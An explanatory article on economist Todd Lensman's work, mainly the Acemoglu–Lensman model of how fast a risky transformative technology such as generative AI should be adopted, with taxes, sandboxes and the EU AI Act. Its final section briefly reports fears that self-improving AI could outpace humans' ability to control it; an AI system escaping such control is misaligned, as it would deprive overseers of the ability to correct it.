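# Todd Lensman and the Economics of Regulating Transformative Technologies

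## Who is Todd Lensman, and what question does his paper with Daron Acemoglu ask?

Todd Lensman is an economist who studies innovation and economic growth, particularly how firms choose which technologies to develop and which to use. He is an assistant professor of business administration at Harvard Business School, according to *New Ladder Faculty*, Harvard University's list of appointments for 2025–26. His main contribution to the debate about AI policy is a short article written with Daron Acemoglu, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that promises faster growth in many industries but may turn out to do serious harm. Their main example is generative AI, which produces text, code and images.

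### Career and other research

Lensman took a BA in economics and mathematics at Cornell in 2019 and completed his PhD at MIT in May 2025, with Daron Acemoglu, Michael Whinston and Jacob Moscona as advisers. His curriculum vitae from October 2024 lists a post as Acemoglu's research assistant from 2022 to 2024 and teaching in Acemoglu's doctoral course on economic growth in 2023 (Lensman 2024). He was therefore Acemoglu's student and research assistant when their joint paper first appeared in the summer of 2023. Acemoglu has also written a good deal about AI on his own, and nothing in the joint paper commits Lensman to the views in that work.

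Lensman's first journal article appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in January 2022. He and Maxim Troshkin, who had taught him at Cornell, studied taxation and social insurance under ambiguity. Economists call a bet ambiguous, rather than merely risky, when the odds are unknown, as when drawing a ball from an urn of unknown contents. They found conditions under which a government facing ambiguity does best to reform its policies from time to time rather than fix a plan for every possible shock at the outset. Uncertainty is simpler in the later paper with Acemoglu, where society starts with a single probability that the technology is dangerous and revises it. Readers who doubt that anyone can put a number on the chance of an AI disaster may prefer the earlier approach.

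Lensman and Rebekah Dix, who is now at Yale, have studied cancer treatments that combine several drugs. A company that proves a combination works also raises sales of the other companies' drugs in it, but collects none of that money. This should make companies reluctant to test combinations, and the data are consistent with this. Combinations make up 49% of the cancer trials that firms sponsor alone, compared with 63% of those with public funding. Dix presented the work in February 2026 at a conference of the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency. The two have also written that competition authorities should be sceptical when merging firms promise to get cheaper supplies.

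### How concentrated research can delay a better technology

Apart from the joint paper, Lensman's work closest to AI is the first chapter of his thesis, *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation* (Lensman, 2025). The five US public companies with the largest research budgets, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, now account for 22.5% of all American spending on research and development, nearly double their share a decade earlier. Lensman asks whether it matters who does the research, even if the total amount stays the same.

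Suppose an industry knows one technology well, and a new one arrives that allows faster growth in the long run but is still poorly understood. Each firm has a team of scientists and must decide which technology they should work on. A firm with twenty years' experience of the old technology is good at improving it, but that skill does not carry over to the new one. Its scientists will achieve more next year if they keep working on the old technology. A start-up has no such skill to give up, so it has more reason to try the new one. In Lensman's model, the established firm holds back only because it would give up the benefit of its experience. He assumes that it is no worse than the start-up at the new technology and that the two technologies do not compete for customers.

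Part of what each firm learns also becomes public knowledge, which makes further research on the same technology easier for everyone. Economists call this a knowledge spillover. When established firms keep improving the old technology, they make it more attractive to start-ups too. If they do enough of the research, the start-ups abandon the new technology and join them, and the economy may stay with the slower, old technology for good. Each firm chooses sensibly by its own standards but ignores how its choice changes what is worth studying for the others.

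Lensman measures concentration by the number of scientists one firm can manage, keeping the total number in the economy fixed. Bigger teams build up expertise faster, so concentration raises growth when only one technology is available. When firms can choose between an old technology and a new one, concentration has opposing effects on whether they switch. Large teams would make more progress with the new technology, but they have also accumulated more expertise in the old one by the time the new one arrives. Impatient firms, which give little weight to distant growth, tend to keep the old technology, and in that case more concentration makes a switch less likely.

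He illustrates this with an example in which the old technology gives growth of 2% a year and the new one 2.5%. The economy switches only if public knowledge about the new technology starts at more than about 0.87 times public knowledge about the old, and greater concentration raises that threshold. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare, would switch in some cases where firms do not. The 0.87 figure is not very reliable, because Lensman simplified the calculation by setting spillovers among established firms to zero, although his own patent data suggest that they exist.

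The patent evidence covers US public companies from 1980 to 2021. He compared firms that had a lot of patenting experience when a new technology emerged with firms that had little. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of experience is associated with 23% fewer patents in the new technology over the next ten years. Experienced firms then catch up in patent numbers. The result is a carefully controlled correlation that fits the theory but doesn't prove that expertise is the cause.

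His most vivid example is the mRNA vaccine. A conventional vaccine exposes the immune system to a weakened germ or a piece of one, while an mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making the piece themselves. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman removed the last big technical obstacle in 2005, but hardly any large drug companies took an interest. Four young firms, including Moderna and BioNTech, did much more of the patented research on mRNA therapies than the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies combined.

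Lensman thinks the big companies left mRNA research mostly to new firms because they had better uses for the expertise they already had. On average, only 3% of the citations in patents on mRNA therapies are to patents on conventional vaccines, which supports the idea that the old knowledge was of little use for the new task. The usual explanation would be that the big companies did not want to undercut their own products, but he thinks this fails because the new firms were mostly pursuing diseases that had no vaccine or treatment. The big companies were also capable of the work, since several took it up after the technology had succeeded against COVID-19. He argues that if they had controlled more of the research, the world might have gone into the pandemic without this technology.

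That last step is speculative. It rests on one case, chosen after the technology had succeeded, and decentralised research would look less good if we also counted the promising technologies that small firms pursued without success. Pfizer, a large incumbent, also helped at the end as BioNTech's partner on one of the first two approved COVID-19 vaccines.

Lensman draws a cautious lesson for AI. The large technology companies have a reason to build AI into products they already sell, such as office software and internet search, even if more radical uses, like automated drug discovery or teaching that adapts to each pupil, hold greater promise. Concentrated research may therefore speed up existing uses of AI and leave better ones unexplored. He suggests that competition and innovation policy should consider the variety of firms doing research, even where there is no ordinary threat to competition.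 But he has not tested the theory on AI, and his model assumes that every firm is small compared with its industry, which does not describe these five companies well. He names very large firms as a subject for later work.

### The question of the joint paper

In that chapter, the danger is that a good technology comes too late, whereas the paper with Acemoglu is about a technology that might come too soon. The chapter is about innovation, meaning which technology firms improve. In the joint paper, the new technology already exists, and the decision is about adoption, meaning how many sectors of the economy use it.

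Acemoglu and Lensman call a technology transformative if every sector can use it and it makes output grow faster than the old technology does. It may also be dangerous, but nobody knows at the start whether it is. If it is, people discover at some unpredictable date that it does lasting harm in the sectors using it, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. They ask how quickly sectors should adopt the technology while its danger is uncertain, whether firms would adopt it at that pace on their own, and what a regulator could do if they would not.

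People were debating these questions in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Many people also worried about more immediate misuse, such as disinformation. The letter included no calculation to justify six months rather than zero or sixty. The debate lacked a way to weigh the benefits lost by waiting against the harm avoided. Acemoglu and Lensman offered one, but for using the technology rather than training it.

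Lensman and Acemoglu circulated the paper in July 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation that distributes economists' work before journals publish it. *American Economic Review: Insights*, a journal for short papers, published it in September 2024, and it then became the third chapter of Lensman's thesis. The central message, that adoption should be gradual, stayed the same, but two claims in the abstract became narrower.

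In the first version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman described the best path of adoption as "gradual and convex". Convex means that few sectors adopt at first and the pace then picks up. In the published abstract, the path is "typically convex", so there are exceptions.

The more important change narrowed a surprising result from the 2023 abstract. Acemoglu and Lensman had written that a technology promising faster growth should spread more slowly if its potential harm rises in proportion to the productivity it brings. In 2024 they added that the damages must also be large, and the thesis version has a separate section on small damages. Anyone who quotes the 2023 abstract to show that more powerful AI always calls for slower adoption is relying on a broader claim than the one Acemoglu and Lensman ended up making.

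### Four ideas behind the model

The model rests on four ideas that are familiar from ordinary life, and it is easier to follow with these in hand.

Most people would rather have £100 today than £100 in ten years. Economists express this with a **discount rate**, the yearly rate at which future output counts for less than present output. At 4% a year, the rate in the thesis version's numerical examples, £100 in ten years counts as about £67 now, and £100 in fifty years as less than £14. Delaying a benefit therefore lowers its present value. Discounting also gives less weight to harms in the far future, which is one reason people who agree on all the facts about a risk can still disagree about what to do.

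You can learn from the absence of bad news. Suppose 20 of 100 used cars have a faulty gearbox, and half of the faulty gearboxes still working at the start of any year break down during it. You buy one of the cars and drive it for a year without trouble. By then ten of the 20 bad cars will have failed, leaving 90 running cars, of which ten are bad. The chance that yours is faulty has fallen from one in five to one in nine. After a second year without trouble, it is one in 17. The chance never reaches zero, and it falls more slowly if faulty gearboxes take longer to break down. If they usually lasted twenty years, you would learn almost nothing from one year without trouble.

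Suppose a school replaces its textbooks with tablets, then finds two years later that the tablets are bad for pupils' reading. It can go back to the books only if it kept them. In the joint paper, irreversibility is the chance that a sector already using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster. Where that chance is high, waiting can be better, even for a technology that looks good on average, because the sector can keep using the old technology while evidence comes in. If switching back were always quick and free, there would be much less reason to wait.

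Suppose a household saves £400 each winter by heating its home with a wood stove. The smoke does £1,000 worth of damage to health along the street, but only £100 of this falls on the household itself. The household will light the stove because it comes out £300 ahead, even though the street as a whole loses £600. Economists call the £900 of damage to the neighbours an externality. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, the £1,000 is the social damage and the £100 is the private damage. A firm deciding whether to use a transformative technology is in a similar position, except that it has to decide before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful.

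## How fast should a risky new technology be adopted?

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a social planner who chooses the technology in every sector and can change those choices at any moment. Firms choose differently because they bear only part of the harm a technology causes, so the planner's choices are the standard for judging theirs.

### The planner's model

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy has many sectors, whose outputs add up to a single total. Each sector uses either the old technology or the new one. A sector using the old technology produces Qₒ, the quality of that technology. A sector i using the new technology produces αᵢQₙ, where Qₙ is the new technology's quality and αᵢ measures how well it suits that sector. Qₒ grows at a rate gₒ each year, and Qₙ grows at a faster rate gₙ.

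After a disaster, any sector using the new technology suffers damages of δᵢQₙ a year, which grow with Qₙ as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman reason that misuse draws on the same abilities as use, so a system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. The symbol ηᵢ stands for irreversibility, and a sector that cannot switch back suffers the damages permanently. Their example of irreversibility is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it is clear that pupils learn less.

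The planner starts with a belief μ, the probability that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. While nothing happens, the belief falls by Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)  (1)

This is the earlier used-car calculation in continuous time. If μ is 20% and λ is 5% a year, the belief falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year. Once it reaches 5%, it falls by only about 0.25 percentage points a year.

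The planner learns about the danger only as time passes, and would learn just as quickly if no sector used the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) calls this assumption "lab learning" and disputes it.

The planner maximises expected output Y minus damages D, discounted at the rate ρ:

V(0) = E ∫ e^(−ρt) (Y(t) − D(t)) dt  (2)

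The planner is risk neutral, so a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as losing 1 for certain. Any caution in the results therefore comes from somewhere other than a dislike of gambling. The sum in (2) is finite only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate:

ρ > gₙ  (3)

### When should a sector switch?

Let V be the value of the economy before a disaster and W its value afterwards. The planner's choices satisfy two equations:

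ρV = max { Y + μλ(E(W) − V) } + dV/dt  (4)

ρW = max { Y − D } + dW/dt  (5)

Equation (4) values the economy like an investment. The yearly return is current output plus any rise in the economy's value, minus the expected loss from a disaster, which arrives at the rate μλ. Equation (5) calculates the same return after the disaster, when damages reduce output and the stuck sectors cannot choose their technology.

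Acemoglu and Lensman then assume that damages are at least as large as the output the new technology produces:

αᵢ ≤ δᵢ  (6)

After a disaster, the planner therefore moves every sector that can switch back to the old technology. And because outputs and damages simply add up across sectors, the planner can consider each sector separately. Before a disaster, sector i should use the new technology if

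αᵢQₙ − Qₒ > μληᵢ { Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δᵢ − αᵢ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) }  (7)

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by what a trapped sector loses. It loses the old technology's output and also suffers damages in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing yearly amount into a lump sum today. For example, 100 a year growing at 2% and discounted at 4% is worth 100/0.02, or 5,000, today.

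In the paper's numerical example, the new technology grows at 2.6% and the old one at 2%. After thirty years without a disaster, a sector that would make 100 with the old technology would make 120 with the new one, a gain of 20 a year. The chance that a disaster comes in the next year and traps the sector in the new technology is about 0.13%. If damages would be twice the sector's output, being trapped would cost about 13,600. The expected loss is 0.13% of that, or 18, which is less than the gain, so the sector should switch. If damages would be three times its output, being trapped would cost about 22,100, for an expected loss of 29, so it should wait.

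The planner can reverse any choice until the disaster strikes, and so only needs to compare one year's gain with one year's risk. The benefit of waiting is close to what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

If α and η are the same in every sector, (7) reduces to a single damage threshold, L. Sectors with δᵢ below L should use the new technology, and the rest should wait:

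(L − α)/(ρ − gₙ) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gₒ)  (8)

Here q is the logarithm of Qₙ/Qₒ, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. L is the largest potential damage, relative to the technology's quality, that society should accept at that moment. It rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one and as the belief in a disaster falls. It is lower where sectors are more likely to get stuck. By Proposition 1, L also falls when the new technology grows faster, for a given belief and quality gap.

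### Why adoption starts slowly and then speeds up

If every sector switched to the new technology at once and a disaster then happened, many of the most dangerous uses would be impossible to undo. The planner avoids this by letting the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first. As long as no disaster happens, every sector eventually switches, because the planner comes to think a disaster is less likely and the new technology's quality advantage over the old one keeps growing.

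With the starting values in the paper's example, no quality advantage would be large enough to justify using the new technology in the most dangerous sectors, because the damages grow with the advantage. Adoption in those sectors has to wait until the believed probability of a disaster falls.

Adoption is convex because halving μ, the chance of a disaster, roughly doubles L, the excess of damages over output that the planner can accept. L roughly doubles both when μ falls from 20% to 10% and when it falls from 2% to 1%, but the later doubling starts from a higher base and so allows adoption in many more sectors.

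Proposition 3 makes the exception precise. Once the new technology is the more productive one, the threshold accelerates whenever its growth lead, gₙ − gₒ, is below a bound that rises without limit over time. In the paper's example the bound starts at about 6.4 percentage points, while the growth leads are 0.6 and 1.8 points, so both adoption curves accelerate until every sector has switched. Only a technology with an enormous growth lead would break the pattern, and only for a while. (Anyone using the 2023 version should know that Acemoglu and Lensman printed this condition the wrong way round there, although the proof has it right.)

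Whether adoption accelerates also depends on how sectors differ. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider sectors that face equal damages but gain different amounts from the new technology. Learning then tends to make adoption slow down over time. They prove this only for the limiting case where both technologies grow at the same rate and the chance of a disaster is already low. All versions of their model support gradual adoption, but only some support a slow start followed by a rush.

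### The published example

Acemoglu and Lensman set the old technology's growth at 2% a year, about the trend in rich countries, and the discount rate at 4%. The new technology grows at either 2.6% or 3.8%. They based these two rates on a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. They set the initial chance of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser harms.

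The remaining values are assumptions without evidence. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back. Damages range evenly from one to five times a sector's output, and the two technologies start out equally good.

Acemoglu and Lensman report full adoption after about 40 years with the slower growth rate and almost 60 years with the faster one. They show adoption before then only as curves. The adoption percentages below were calculated for this report using equation (8), and each applies if no disaster has happened by that year.

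| Year | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Adoption, new technology growing at 2.6% | Adoption, new technology growing at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

On the same calculation, the last sectors switch around year 43 with slower growth and year 59 with faster growth. A disaster has a 17% chance of interrupting either path within the first 40 years.

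With slower growth, no sector switches for about 18 years. This is partly because of the risk of disaster, and partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one and is still only 6% better after ten years. At the outset, it would have to be 25% better before even the safest sector should use it. If a technology arrived with a larger lead than that, at least the safest sector would adopt it immediately, so the 18-year delay should not be read as advice about generative AI.

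Even in the column for faster growth, 70% of sectors should still not be using the new technology by year 40, when it is twice as productive as the old one.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. One is that a better technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Damages grow at the same rate as the technology, so a sector that can't switch away from a fast-growing technology faces a much bigger total loss. If damages exceed output by 100 in the first year after a disaster, the present value of all the losses is about 7,100 at 2.6% growth and 50,000 at 3.8% growth.

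The other reason is that delay sacrifices a smaller share of the technology's value. When output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, most of that value lies in the distant future, so the planner can wait a few years and still get nearly all of it. If all goes well, the new technology is worth about 71 times its current yearly output at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. At the higher rate, waiting a year to avoid a permanent loss means giving up only about 1/500 of the technology's value.

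Yet sectors start adopting the faster-growing technology earlier, around year 9 instead of year 18. The first to switch are those where damages would only just cancel out output. For them the last term in (7) is zero, so the decision depends only on the new technology's current lead, not its future growth. A faster-growing technology builds that lead sooner.

As the planner moves on to more dangerous sectors, the last term grows and the order reverses. In the example, the two adoption curves cross around year 22, when about 7% of sectors have switched. By Proposition 2, there is always some date after which faster growth means less adoption, or equal adoption once every sector has switched. That date comes sooner the faster the technology grows.

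### What happens near the discount rate

If the new technology grew as fast as the discount rate or faster, its future output would have infinite present value and the planner could not compare one path with another. Condition (3) rules this out. It also excludes part of the forecast behind the example, because adding McKinsey's top figure of 3.6 percentage points to 2% growth gives 5.6%, which is above the 4% discount rate. With these numbers, the model can't be used to analyze AI growth that fast.

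Adoption falls to zero as the new technology's growth rate, gₙ, approaches the discount rate, ρ (Proposition 2). Raising gₙ from 3.8% to 3.9% cuts adoption in year 40 from 30% to 16%, and at 3.99% adoption is under 2%. Near the limit, the benefits are so large and so distant that delay hardly reduces them, while a permanent disaster would be ruinous.

The contrast between the table's two columns therefore depends heavily on the choice of a 3.8% growth rate, which is only 0.2 points below the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% and everything else unchanged, equation (8) gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, with the faster technology ahead throughout. Proposition 2 still holds, but the reversal comes too late to affect any sector. The surprising result is mathematically correct, but its practical importance depends on growth being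 close to the discount rate.

### When damages are small or do not grow

Acemoglu and Lensman tested two of their own assumptions about damages, and in both cases the result reverses.

Suppose first that damages are smaller than output, say 40% of it. After a disaster, the new technology still produces a net 60% of its former output, so the old technology is better only until the new one is about 1.67 times as productive. If the two start out equally productive, that takes 85 years when the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster and 28 years when it grows 1.8 points faster. A sector that can't switch back is therefore eventually better off with the new technology despite the damages, and sooner if growth is faster. By Proposition 4, faster growth raises adoption among sectors with small damages.

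Gradual adoption can still be best for these sectors, because being stuck with the technology is harmful for a time. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when the size of the damages is unknown, any chance of large damages justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damages are small, because a sector might switch to the technology and then be unable to switch back.

The other variant, in the *Online Appendix*, keeps damages large but fixes them at one to five times a sector's initial output. Because damages no longer grow with the technology, its output eventually exceeds them. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth now speeds up adoption, and that adoption is much quicker at either growth rate. Solving their condition with the example's numbers gives full adoption in about year 21 with slower growth, down from 43, and about year 10 with faster growth, down from 59.

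No other change Acemoglu and Lensman try makes as much difference, so a reader's view of their surprising result should depend mostly on whether harm grows with capability. They argue that many of the feared dangers of AI do grow this way, which seems right for disinformation and cyberattacks. But the main model also requires damages in a stuck sector to keep pace with the technology forever, with nobody finding a way to limit them. That is plausible for some harms, such as the lasting loss of a working democracy, but much less so for the harm from chatbots that a school system has trouble removing.

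## Which taxes and restrictions does the model support?

Acemoglu and Lensman put one firm in each sector and let it keep everything it produces as profit. The firm knows what the planner knows and is equally patient, but it follows rule (7) with its private damages, γᵢ, in place of the social damages, δᵢ. Private damages never exceed social damages, and where they are smaller, the firm expects to lose less from a disaster and so switches sooner than the planner would.

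### Too early, and sometimes in the wrong order

Like the planner, these firms wait for evidence, but they don't wait long enough. By Proposition 5, their adoption responds to growth rates as the planner's does, and even falls to zero as the new technology's growth approaches the discount rate.

To show the size of the error, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that private damages are the square root of social damages. A sector that would do harm worth four times its output bears half of that harm, and one that would do harm equal to its output bears all of it. They plot the result as curves. The figures below and the other worked numbers in this section are this reference's calculations from the paper's equations and example values.

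If the new technology grows at 2.6%, 92% of sectors would use it by year 30 without regulation, compared with 29% at the optimum. At 3.8% growth, the shares would be 37% and 14%. Adoption starts at the same time with or without regulation, around year 18 in the slower case, because the safest sector bears all its own damages. The market then adopts too quickly, finishing around year 31, while the planner would finish around year 43.

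Proposition 6 shows that, in general, the market's damage threshold is never below the planner's, and it rises faster wherever an extra unit of social damage adds less than one unit of private damage. In year 30 of the example, about 15% of sectors a year would switch, but the best rate would be 3.5%. The example's square-root relationship is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The model also does not account for firms that pass much of the benefit on to their customers, which have less reason to switch and might do so too late.

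Sectors can adopt a technology in the wrong order as well as at the wrong speed. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for social media platforms. Suppose a platform would do harm worth 4 times its output but bear only 1.2 times its output, while a hospital would do harm worth 2 times its output and bear 1.8 times, because injured patients go elsewhere or sue. At 2.6% growth, the hospital should adopt around year 29 and the platform around year 40. Without regulation, the platform adopts first, in year 21, and the hospital follows in year 27, a reversal that a count of adopting sectors would not reveal.

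### A separate tax for each sector

A government could charge each firm for the harm it ignores. The use tax that makes firm i choose as the planner would is

τᵢ = μληᵢ (δᵢ − γᵢ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)  (12)

The tax equals the chance that a disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of the damages that would fall on others. It is higher when the sector is more likely to be trapped and when the firm would bear less of the harm.

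Suppose a sector has social damages of 4 and private damages of 2, and μλη is initially 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.005. With 2.6% growth, the damages to others are worth 2/0.014, or about 143 times the sector's yearly output. Multiplying this by μλη gives a tax of 71% of output. With 3.8% growth, the damages are worth 1,000 times yearly output, and the tax is 500%.

Nobody would pay a tax of five times what they produce, so this tax amounts to a ban. At 3.8% growth, it stays above the sector's whole output for about 36 years. The period is this long, and adoption at 3.8% is slow, because the growth rate is close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5%, the initial tax would be 83% of output.

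At 2.6% growth, the tax looks more like an ordinary tax by the time it affects firms' decisions. No firm wants the new technology at the start, since it is no better than the old one. The tax delays this sector's switch from around year 29 to around year 40, when the new technology's advantage is worth 21% of output, just enough to cover the 12% tax and the firm's own expected loss of 9%.

Proposition 7 describes how the tax changes as long as no disaster happens. Its yearly growth rate is

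gₙ − λ(1 − μ)

Growing damages raise the tax, while the falling chance of a disaster lowers it. The tax eventually shrinks to zero only if people learn faster than the technology improves (λ > gₙ). In the example λ is 5%, so the tax falls from the start at both growth rates. If a disaster took 50 years to arrive on average instead of 20, λ would be 2% and the tax bill would rise forever. Even then it would shrink as a share of the sector's output, because the tax bill and output both grow with Qₙ and their ratio changes only with μ.

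To set this tax, a regulator needs to know the social damages, private damages and chance of getting stuck for every sector, as well as the probability and likely timing of a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this is a lot to ask. The regulator does not need to know the technology's productivity in each sector, since α doesn't appear in (12) and the firm can judge that for itself. But the tax works as intended only if the firm shares the regulator's view of the danger. If its managers think a disaster is impossible, they will ignore even the part of the loss that the firm would bear, and the tax will be too low.

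In principle, a tax on the actual damage after a disaster would lead firms that expected it to behave just as they do under the use tax. Acemoglu and Lensman set this option aside partly because firms might not believe the government would impose the tax. By the time a disaster has happened, every firm that can leave the new technology has left and the others are stuck, so the tax would no longer change anyone's choice of technology.

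That argument depends on an assumption that fits their disinformation example badly. They require private damages to be at least as large as the output from the new technology:

αᵢ ≤ γᵢ  (11)

A firm then wants to stop using the technology after a disaster. If the platform bore only 0.5 instead of 1.2, it would want to use the technology even after a disaster, once the technology was more than twice as productive as the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman mention this extra problem in a footnote. If a business profits from the harm, a tax that ends when the disaster happens is not enough, and the government would also need a tax or a ban afterwards.

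### One tax for everyone

Setting a single tax rate requires less information about each sector. If all sectors gain equally from the new technology and are equally likely to get stuck, firms facing the same tax differ only in their private damages, so those with the lowest private damages always switch first. By Proposition 8, a higher tax makes all firms wait longer but can't change the order in which they switch.

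This does no harm if damages are positively affiliated, meaning that sectors with higher social damages also have higher private damages. The market order is then already right, and one tax can correct the timing completely. Writing κ(δ) for the private damages of a sector with social damages δ, the right tax is

τ = μλη (L − κ(L))Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)  (13)

This tax comes from applying equation (12) to the sector at the damage threshold L, which should be just about to switch. More dangerous sectors bear more private damage, so the same tax keeps them from switching too. Safer sectors have already found it worthwhile to switch.

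The table uses the square-root example with 2.6% growth. Taxes are shares of a sector's output with the new technology.

| Year | Best adoption | Adoption without a tax | Single tax for all sectors | Separate tax for a sector with damages of 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 1% | 30% |
| 25 | 14% | 36% | 4% | 24% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 7% | 19% |
| 35 | 50% | 100% | 9% | 15% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 12% | 12% |

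The single tax rises over time while the separate tax falls. Switching becomes more worthwhile in each sector as the years pass, but the next sector to switch is always more dangerous than the last. A government using a single tax would therefore have to keep raising it through decades in which nothing went wrong, which would be hard to defend to voters. It could drop the tax after about year 43, when every sector should have switched.

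For (13), the regulator needs to know how private damages relate to social damages and roughly how dangerous the next sector is. It also needs some confidence that the market order is right. That order is wrong for the platform and the hospital, so any single tax high enough to delay the platform until year 40 also delays the hospital at least that long, which is 11 years more than it should wait.

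In the extreme case, the most harmful sectors bear the least damage themselves, and the market would have sectors adopt the technology in the reverse of the best order. Acemoglu and Lensman show in the *Online Appendix* that the best single tax then keeps every sector from adopting until a certain date, when all adopt at once. If damages averaged three times output, that date would be around year 35. A tax normally lets firms use what they know to decide when to adopt, but in this case that would make things worse.

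### A ban with an end date

Their other proposal is a regulatory sandbox, which lets sectors with social damages below some threshold use the technology freely and bars sectors above it from using the technology until a set date. Regulators usually use the term for a supervised trial in which a few firms test a product under relaxed rules.

This can change the order in which sectors switch, because the regulator sorts them by the harm they would do to everyone. Proposition 9 shows that some sandbox is better than leaving firms alone, as long as every firm bears less than the full damages. The first firm above the line to switch would do so too early because it ignores some of the harm, so making it wait a little longer must help. The ban should last until the gains from releasing the banned sectors that want to switch equal the losses.

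If the regulator in the square-root example bans the technology in the half of sectors where damages exceed three times output, the best date to lift the ban is around year 40. In year 30, half of all sectors would be using the technology, compared with 92% without any policy and 29% at the optimum. The ban is a crude tool because sectors below the cutoff still switch too early, and those just above it wait about five years too long.

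Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining the sandbox with a single tax is better than using either alone, because the ban corrects the order of adoption and the tax slows adoption in the sectors the ban leaves free. The combination works perfectly for the platform and the hospital. A ban keeps the platform out until year 40, and a tax of about 2% of output moves the hospital from year 27 to year 29.

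A regulator can run a sandbox without measuring every sector's damages, as long as it can tell which uses are harmful enough to ban. Choosing when to lift the ban is harder, because that depends on the average harm in the banned group, how likely a disaster still is, and how much better the new technology has become. If the government never lifts the ban, the lost output can easily exceed the harm avoided.

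### How the EU's rules compare

Acemoglu and Lensman defend the idea that regulators know something about damages by pointing to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The proposal set stricter rules for AI systems intended for "high risk" uses, such as running critical infrastructure, managing workers or enforcing the law. They argue that their results support this approach, and that governments should update such rules as AI improves and people learn more about the risks.

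The proposal became law in 2024, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the amendments were in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

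Like the sandbox, the Act sorts uses by their potential for harm, which regulators need to judge only roughly. But the sandbox bans use in dangerous sectors at first and allows it later, whereas the Act lets firms use high-risk systems now without meeting the high-risk rules, which apply from 2027 or 2028. During the 16 months that the delay adds for stand-alone systems, schools and employers may come to depend on them, which is the irreversibility that worries Acemoglu and Lensman.

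The model also doesn't include the EU's reason for the delay. In the model, a regulator relaxes restrictions because time has passed without a disaster, whereas the EU wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements began, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. That's a sensible administrative reason, but it is not evidence that the systems are safe.

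The EU AI Act's high-risk rules let a firm use a system if it takes precautions, such as risk management and human oversight. They don't ban anything for a period. The model includes only use or non-use, so we can't use it to judge whether the EU has chosen the right precautions. The Act also bans some practices outright, and Orrick reports that the Omnibus added to the list. Those bans have no end date, whereas in the model every sector should eventually switch to the new technology if no disaster comes.

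### Slowing use and slowing development

In the model, the new technology improves at the rate gₙ whatever the government does. Every tax and ban above affects who uses it. In 2026, however, calls to slow AI have mostly been about development, meaning how fast AI companies make their models more capable.

More than a thousand employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worry that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown.

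Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. In it, Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

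Acemoglu and Lensman's results neither support nor undermine these plans. In their model, an unused technology does no harm, however capable it becomes, so restricting its use is enough. The signatories fear losing control of a system still in development, before any ordinary business has adopted it. They also describe a race in which companies and countries dare not slow down alone. The model contains no such race, since no firm gains or loses when another switches technology.

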